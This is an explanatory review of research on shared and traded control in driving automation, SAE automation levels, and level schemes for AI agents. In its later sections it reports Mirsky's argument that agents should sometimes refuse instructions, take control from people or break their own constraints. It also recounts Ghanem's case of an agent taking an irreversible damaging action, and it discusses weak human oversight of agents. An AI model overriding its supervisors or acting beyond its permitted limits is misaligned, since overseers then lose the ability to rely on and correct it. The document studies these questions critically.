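A designer who chooses haptic guidance still has to decide when the motor should push. The three participants in the debate had tested this together in an experiment published in 2015. Thirty-two people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h along a single-lane road with no traffic, for about seven minutes in each of five conditions.

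One condition had no guidance. In two others, the motor guided the car towards the lane centre all the time, at normal strength in one and double strength in the other. In the fourth, it pushed only when the computer predicted that the car would soon be more than 50 cm from the centre. The fifth worked like the fourth, but once the motor started, it kept pushing until the predicted distance was within 10 cm. The same kind of hysteresis stops an adaptive system from switching back and forth.

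Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend. The table gives averages, with distances from the lane centre in centimetres. The third column comes from an identical bend earlier in the drive.

| Guidance | Average distance | Largest distance in a bend with guidance on | Largest distance in the bend after it stopped | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
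| None | 23.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 35.1 |
| Near the edge | 21.2 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Near the edge, then back towards the centre | 18.5 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 29.7 |
| Constant | 16.3 | 33.7 | 56.3 | 27.6 |
| Constant, double strength | 14.4 | 26.5 | 68.1 | 24.4 |

Constant guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but all four kinds prevented large errors about equally well. If the aim is only to keep the car in its lane, a driver needs help only near the edge.

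The results after the guidance stopped resemble the lumberjack effect. Drivers who had received the strongest help steered best while it lasted and worst when it ended. Holding the wheel throughout did not keep them from relying on the help. This reliance did not show in the accuracy of their steering while the help lasted, but the force they put on the wheel partly predicted how they would steer afterwards. Under constant guidance, drivers who had been resisting the motor just before it stopped tended to stray further towards the inside of the bend over the next three seconds (correlations of .58 at normal strength and .54 at double strength).

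The loss of accuracy was brief, and the researchers thought it less dangerous than driving without constant guidance. After the strongest guidance stopped, drivers at their closest were on average 3.7 seconds from crossing a lane boundary. Drivers without guidance came within 2.4 seconds during the main part of the drive. But the first figure covers 14 seconds and the second more than six minutes, and a longer drive gives more chances for a close call. In the same final bend, drivers who had never had guidance kept a margin of 5.2 seconds.

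The experiment did not measure situation awareness. It tested spare attention by having drivers respond to red squares on the screen, and they were about 0.03 seconds faster with normal constant guidance than with guidance near the edge. Constant guidance had a clearer advantage in helping drivers know what the automation was doing. Drivers with constant guidance usually noticed that it had stopped, while most drivers with guidance near the edge didn't notice and had no way to, because the motor had hardly ever been pushing.

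People also used the strong guidance very differently. Some resisted it, while others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go would have left the car an average of 15.8 cm from the centre, closer than the average driver managed without help. A driver could therefore stop steering and see no drop in performance.

### How much control people feel they have

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, what happens. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada measured it at different strengths of automation in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021). In each of two experiments, 30 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage, and they were not told about this help.

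This is the basic blend with the machine's input always exactly on target. At 90% automation (*a* = 0.9), a cursor that would have been 100 pixels from the target appears 10 pixels away.

After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much in control they had felt. The table compares these ratings with those for unaided tracking.

| Automation | Feeling of control compared with no automation |
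|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% | No clear difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| 100% | Lower |

People could therefore lose most of their influence over the cursor without clearly feeling less in control. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to preserve operators' sense of agency, and they hope this will help keep people in the loop.

The result could also be a warning. Ueda and colleagues show joystick recordings that strayed further from the target as automation increased, while the visible cursor stayed close to it. A person helped in this way feels in control and thinks they are doing well, but would do badly if the help stopped. Self-ratings of awareness can mislead in the same way.

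Ueda and colleagues contrast their work with a flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, which automated whole steps of a task one after another. Participants felt less in control as the computer took over more steps. Together, the results suggest that people feel more in control when they keep moving the controls, but the studies used different tasks, and neither result shows that people were more aware of the situation.

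### Sharing and switching side by side

The best way to compare sharing and switching is to give the same drivers the same automation and change only how they interact with it. De Winter and colleagues found only a few experiments that compared the two directly, although they cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation in traded control.

Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with 11 drivers, who steered around ten obstacles on each run of a simulated course. The researchers hid two of the obstacles from the driver and another two from the computer. The drivers tried three ways of combining control:

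- With Autopilot, the driver pressed a button to take over.
- With Active Safety, the computer took over when it predicted a collision.
- With haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel throughout.

The drivers also completed the course without help, and the computer completed it alone. Each driver did three runs per condition, so each way of combining control had 66 encounters with obstacles the driver couldn't see and 66 with obstacles the computer couldn't detect.

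Combining control reduced the number of hits when either the driver or the computer had failed to detect an obstacle. Autopilot did worst when the computer had missed one, and Active Safety did worst when the driver couldn't see one. Haptic shared control performed best overall, but combining control also occasionally led to hits on obstacles that both could detect.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of sharing, but the researchers compared collisions and manoeuvres, not what the drivers understood. They had also told the drivers to expect missed obstacles, and one in five is a very high failure rate, so we can't tell from the experiment whether haptic control would keep a driver alert after months without a failure.

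Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested a gradual handover. In a motion simulator, thirty drivers played *Angry Birds* on a touch screen while the car drove itself. When a stationary car appeared ahead, an alarm sounded and they had five or seven seconds to take over and change lanes. In one condition, they got full control as soon as they steered or braked. In the other, the computer kept guiding the wheel after they took over. Each driver did ten handovers in each condition.

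With the haptic handover, drivers followed a more consistent path, accelerated sideways less sharply and were clear of a collision course sooner, but they passed closer to the stationary car. Van Dintel thinks they passed closer because the computer always guided a four-second lane change. In the five-second scenarios, drivers took about two seconds to respond, so they reached the obstacle before the guided lane change was complete. A driver who needs to swerve sharply may have to steer against guidance designed for a smooth manoeuvre.

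There were four collisions with the abrupt handover and one with the haptic handover. This difference is not good evidence for sharing, because in all five the driver failed to respond in time, and the two conditions were the same until the driver responded. A logging error also shortened 45 of the 150 seven-second warnings in the abrupt condition to five seconds. Van Dintel analysed these with the other five-second handovers, but they still gave drivers in that condition more chances to respond too late.

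Drivers responded to the alarm about equally quickly in both conditions and did not clearly prefer either. Van Dintel did not measure situation awareness. The experiment tested how to give control back to drivers who weren't paying attention, since all of them were playing a game when the alarm sounded. It therefore provides little evidence about whether constant sharing prevents people from falling out of the loop.

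De Winter and colleagues describe a third comparison, on a test track, in which the same control program guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one under both traded and shared control. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, drivers could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but they felt the wheel resist. They preferred shared control, though both arrangements can be annoying.

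### Active hands and an absent mind

The claim that sharing control keeps people more aware therefore rests mainly on results about steering, collisions and feelings of control. Petermeijer says it is plausible that physical involvement keeps drivers engaged, but that there is "currently little evidence to support this claim". After long use, a driver might stop paying attention while still holding the wheel.

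Other experiments suggest that sharing control could either raise or lower awareness. In early tests of a motorised steering wheel at the University of Michigan, haptic help improved path following by at least 30% and could reduce visual demand by 29%. Drivers could use the spare attention to watch for pedestrians or, as in Endsley's argument about competing tasks, turn it to something else, such as reading a message.

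A 2021 study separately varied how much of the road drivers saw and how much they steered during automated driving. Drivers who did a lot of both later reacted 0.55 seconds faster than those who did little of either, and their steering varied 37% less. The benefits of seeing and steering appeared to be additive. This supports Abbink's view that manual involvement helps in ways other than making people look at the road, although faster reactions are again only an indirect sign of awareness.

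Traded control doesn't always reduce awareness either. De Winter and colleagues point to experiments in which automated driving improved awareness, because drivers had a reason to stay attentive and no longer had to put effort into steering. Similarly, students in the boxes game understood more when the computer made the choices.

*A Review of Shared Control in Automated Vehicles* found that evaluations with real drivers had come to use more participants, better test platforms and more points of comparison. Recent work also covers other questions, such as which designs drivers will accept, which Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) studied in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*.

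Some of the newest work combines sharing with discrete levels, so designers evidently don't have to choose between them. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) build a simplified model from a computer simulation of a driver's thinking. They then treat driving as a game in which the automation must keep the car safe whatever the model driver does. Each level of automation is a different set of actions the automation may take. If it can't guarantee safety at one level, the designer changes the available actions or makes the driver model more detailed. No human drivers took part, so the study doesn't show how aware people would be.

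Petermeijer thinks the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the automation can give. He prefers traded control on a well-marked motorway, where the car can warn the driver early or stop safely by itself. He prefers haptic shared control where the automation may reach its limits without notice, because the driver can correct an error as it happens. In the most complex city traffic, he thinks the driver may have to switch off even the shared system.

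He presents this as a sensible hypothesis, but it depends mostly on how fast a person can act. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much warning a driver will get, so Petermeijer recommends either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands kept near the wheel. The second option gives up continuous sharing and keeps only the quick access to the controls.

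## How are levels used for cars and AI agents today?

Carmakers, regulators and journalists mostly describe driving automation with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. Researchers have since applied its numbering and Sheridan's older scale to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

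### Six levels of driving

SAE International's *J3016* (2018) divides driving into steering, controlling the speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. It also assigns the fallback, which is the job of driving on or stopping safely when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. The table summarises these duties. The 2021 edition kept the same six levels.

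| Level | Who steers and controls the speed? | Who watches the road? | Who handles the fallback? | Where does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
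| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, gives examples of the levels. A car that either keeps itself in the centre of its lane or keeps its distance from the car in front is at level 1, and a car that does both at once is at level 2. A system that drives by itself in traffic jams is at level 3, and a local driverless taxi is at level 4.

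Sheridan's steps describe a single decision, while the driving levels assign duties that last as long as a feature is on and its conditions hold. The driving levels don't specify whether the computer offers options, needs approval or reports what it did. One level 2 car may change lanes by itself while another waits for the driver to agree, which would put them at different steps on Sheridan's scale.

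A level describes the feature in use rather than the whole car, so a driver might use a level 2 feature on the motorway and drive at level 0 through town. The conditions a feature is designed for, which SAE International calls its operational design domain, matter as much as its level. They include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the light. SAE acknowledges that a system's role and its operating conditions are separate axes, which the standard combines into one set of levels for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that can handle mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build.

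A higher level therefore relieves the person of more duties, but the machine isn't necessarily more capable. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, point out that the standard uses its levels to name categories, but people keep reading them as a ranking. Some manufacturers advertise hands-free driving systems as "Level 2+", although the driver still has to watch the road. Kim and colleagues also cite a survey from before the first level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Their own evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from one workshop with seven experts.

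### From level 2 to level 3

At level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level 3, she can stop watching while the feature is on, but she has to respond if the car asks her to take over. She also has to notice obvious faults, such as a broken suspension, that may not trigger a request.

A driver no longer has to watch the road once she switches on a level 3 feature, but she may have to drive again within seconds. Her attention can't shift that quickly, because she has to look up, work out where the other cars are and decide what to do. SAE International wants the car's request to take over to come early enough for "a typical person" to respond appropriately, but doesn't give a number of seconds. Some drivers will be slower than a typical person, and any driver may be slower when tired or absorbed in a film.

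Hands-free level 2 systems make the boundary between levels 2 and 3 harder to recognise. At either level, the driver may sit with her hands in her lap while the car steers and brakes. She must keep watching the road at level 2 but may read a message at level 3, and she can't tell from the way the car moves which level applies.

The level also doesn't show whether the driver is doing her part. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each role by what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, so a driver who ignores the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. This makes sense for assigning duties, but a regulator who wants to know whether anyone is watching the road needs other evidence.

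### When nobody takes over

Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 critique of level 3 by Inagaki and Sheridan, who asked what happens if the driver doesn't respond to a prompt to take over. Under the 2016 edition, the system prompted the driver and switched itself off after an appropriate time, leaving nobody in control of the car if the driver had not taken over by then.

Inagaki and Sheridan used the ten-step scale to design better requests. The table compares two of them with the original.

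| Type of request | If the driver takes over | If she refuses | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 (2016) | System switches off | She has no way to refuse | System switches off |
| Sheridan's level 5 | System switches off | She has no separate way to refuse | System keeps control and tries to reach safety |
| Sheridan's level 6 | System switches off | System keeps control and tries to reach safety | System switches off |

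They compared the requests by expected value. Let *a* be the benefit if the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit if the system handles the fallback itself, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. If *p* is the probability that she takes over and *v* the probability that she refuses when she has that option, the values are:

- J3016 (2016): *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Level 5: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
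- Level 6: *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*

Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 100, and that 90% of drivers take over and 5% refuse. The original request is then worth −1, the level 6 request 4.3 and the level 5 request 9.6. These numbers are invented, but the level 5 request is best whenever trying to reach safety is better than leaving the car uncontrolled.

The comparison assumes that drivers take over equally often whichever of these requests they get. A driver who knows that the car will handle the situation itself might not bother to take over. With these numbers, the level 5 request would still be worth 6 if nobody responded to it, and the original request would do better only if more than 96% of drivers responded.

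The value of *b* is more uncertain. A system usually requests help because something has failed or it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, so it may be less able to stop safely. If it could always stop safely without a driver, it would be a level 4 system.

Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either adding a level between 3 and 4 or letting a level 3 system handle the fallback when the driver doesn't respond. The 2021 edition moved towards the second option. Its changes include "the possibility of some automated fallback" at level 3, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. But because this is only a possibility, a buyer still can't tell from the label "level 3" what the car will do if she doesn't respond.

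### What drivers do at level 2

There is much more evidence about level 2. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared level 2 with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

The table gives their average effects in standardised units, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means more of the outcome at level 2 than in manual driving.

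| Outcome | Number of effects | Average | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 47 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 | .50 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 37 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 | < .001 |
| Other activities, such as texting | 13 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 | .017 |

The finding that drivers looked away from the road more is the most convincing. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where drivers may have been checking the automation, but glances to other places off the road also increased (0.40). The effect did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias.

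The evidence on other activities is weaker. It comes mostly from three simulator samples, which had a large average effect of 0.76. On real roads the average was only 0.11 and could easily have been due to chance (p = .24). There were also signs of publication bias. But researchers in most of the road studies monitored the drivers or restricted their phone use, so drivers may do more of these activities when they are alone. In two studies that considered experience, only drivers who were used to level 2 systems did more of them while the automation was on. Experiments with first-time users may therefore underestimate what people do after a year with the car.

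Workload was about the same in manual and level 2 driving, even though the car controlled steering and speed at level 2. In questionnaires, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding when they had a secondary task in both conditions (0.58), but not when they only had to drive (0.06). Reaction times suggested instead that level 2 was slightly more demanding (0.13), although bored drivers can also react slowly.

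Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored while supervising and find something else to do, which brings their workload back up. This would explain why they look away more without reporting less work. The suggestion resembles Endsley's argument that operators use the attention freed by automation for competing tasks. The averages are consistent with the boredom explanation but don't test it.

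At level 2, the car controls steering and speed, and designers rely on the driver to watch the road. But in studies, drivers watched the road less than when they drove without automation. Telling them that they remain responsible doesn't solve this, since they were already responsible in these studies.

The danger this adds is harder to estimate. An average of half a standard deviation could reflect many short glances or a few long ones. Under American guidelines, a single glance of more than two seconds is a warning sign, but the regulator wrote them for manual driving. The meta-analysis also did not cover situation awareness or crashes. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, or glance away briefly and still know what the traffic is doing.

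Vasta and Biondi left out level 3, partly because they found only one road study that compared it with manual driving. Evidence from real roads is therefore scarcest at the boundary where the driver's duties change most abruptly.

### Borrowing the levels for AI agents

Levels can also describe what is left for a person to do when an AI agent writes software or manages a warehouse. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out six levels modelled on those for driving. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five levels for software security, adapted from the last two stages of the four-stage model. The table shows what each scheme requires of people.

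| Level | Mirsky | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Program every step in advance | Do the task, perhaps with information from the machine |
| L1 | Do the task and accept or reject suggestions | Consider the machine's proposal, then decide and act |
| L2 | Hand over well-defined sub-tasks and help when the agent needs it | Approve each action before the machine carries it out |
| L3 | Take over when the agent asks | Set limits in advance, supervise, stop the agent if necessary and check a sample of its work |
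| L4 | Override the agent if necessary | Answer for the results, perhaps without hearing about each action |
| L5 | Nothing, since the agent needs no oversight | No such level |

The same level number can mean different work for the human supervisor, depending on the scheme. Mirsky's example at L3 is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. The surgeon has to be ready for a call, much like the driver of a level 3 car. At Ghanem's L3, the agent might not call anyone, so the supervisor has to notice the problem and stop it. A company that advertises a "level 3 agent" therefore tells its customers very little unless it also names the scheme.

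Like the older version of J3016, Mirsky's scale doesn't specify what the agent does if the person fails to respond. This is a weakness because a surgical robot that simply stopped could leave the patient bleeding with nobody in control.

Mirsky mainly argues that agents should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tries to step in front of a car. The form of refusal depends on the level. At L3, the agent may take control from a person for a limited time. At L4, it may break its own constraints, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. That could save lives, but supervisors at L4 rely on those constraints. If the agent can decide when the constraints no longer apply, supervisors also have to judge whether it will decide well.

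### One agent, several levels

Ghanem assigns levels to actions instead of to whole agents. An action's highest allowed level depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the decision has to be made, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information the agent uses.

An agent could therefore test a program with random inputs at L4, as long as it worked on an isolated copy. It could attack a replica of the company's system at L3, but it would need a person's approval (L2) to attack the live system. A person would always decide whether to change the specification, which sets out what the software should do. Setting a level for each task avoids the Defense Science Board's objection to giving a vehicle one level for a whole mission.

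Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five criteria. In one case in the article, an agent on a software platform took a damaging action that it could not reverse, and the data could be recovered only because the platform had kept a snapshot. The company then separated test data from live data, made it easier to restore earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. These measures work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

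At L2, Ghanem wants the person to see the evidence and form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, because people who read the recommendation first may adopt its mistakes. In a controlled study Ghanem cites, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

An approver with two seconds per request can't work this way. Ghanem argues that an operator without enough time, information or skill should not count as oversight. For frequent, reversible actions, checking a sample afterwards may catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve every action.

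Some checks don't need a person. In one experiment that Ghanem describes, taking a majority vote among three versions of a program written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But all three versions can follow a bad specification. Ghanem therefore leaves people with three jobs that other models can't do: deciding what the software is for, answering for its results and keeping the ability to stop it.

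Both schemes are proposals. Mirsky illustrates each level with examples and does not test whether the scale helps people work with agents. Ghanem states the main claims as hypotheses and describes how to refute them. The strongest performance result in the article comes from a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. This shows that such systems can do useful work unsupervised, but not which level helps a supervisor most.

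J3016 differs in that the car industry already uses it. But wide use doesn't show that the levels help drivers, and Vasta and Biondi's results show how far drivers' behaviour can depart from the role a level assigns them.

### Measuring supervision directly

Suppose two programmers each supervise a coding agent at Ghanem's L2. One gets 400 requests a day and approves each in three seconds, which takes 20 minutes in total. The other gets 12 and spends five minutes on each, which takes an hour. The level is the same for both, but only the second programmer has time to understand what she is approving.

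A company could learn more from its records of how long the agent works unattended, how many requests people approve and how often they interrupt. But each of these figures has more than one explanation:

| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long periods of unattended work | The task is safe and has clear limits | Nobody is checking |
| Nearly every request approved | The agent makes good proposals | People approve without reading |
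| Few interruptions | The agent rarely needs correcting | People don't notice its mistakes |

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, helps with the last of these by distinguishing kinds of intervention. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while small children go past. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, she might take the wheel or tell the car to change direction sooner this time. In an office, someone might reject a single decision by an AI system or temporarily change the threshold used to make it.

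Herrmann thinks interventions should be exceptional and temporary, with the system resuming its work afterwards. If people keep having to make the same correction, the organisation should change or replace the system. A count of interruptions would be more useful if it separated good supervision, such as pausing a car for children when the car may be working well, from repeated corrections of the same mistake, which are a sign that the car needs fixing. Like Mirsky's and Ghanem's levels, Herrmann's classification is a proposal based on earlier literature and examples.

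Planting known errors is a more direct test. If a programmer catches 18 of 20 planted flaws, her approvals are meaningful even if she gives them quickly, but they mean very little if she catches only two.

Ghanem also proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which measures whether a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, has the same blind spots as the agent. It divides the reviewer's miss rate for flaws in the agent's work by the reviewer's miss rate for flaws from other sources. Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed pieces of code, and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws from other sources. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the agent's, the reviewer would miss about 20 of the 100 flaws. If the reviewer misses 50, the ratio is 2.5.

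The ratio should be used together with the reviewer's overall miss rate, because a reviewer who misses 90% of all flaws, wherever they come from, has a perfect ratio of 1. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, and people who know about the test may look harder than usual. Ghanem reports related measurements for pairs of AI models, but nobody has yet tested the article's central claim that models from the same source fail together when they build, defend and attack software.

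These measures describe the quality of oversight better than a level does, but the company still needs the level to know whether the reviewer can intervene before the agent acts. Even a reviewer who catches nearly every planted flaw can't prevent a harmful action if the agent acts first and reports afterwards.
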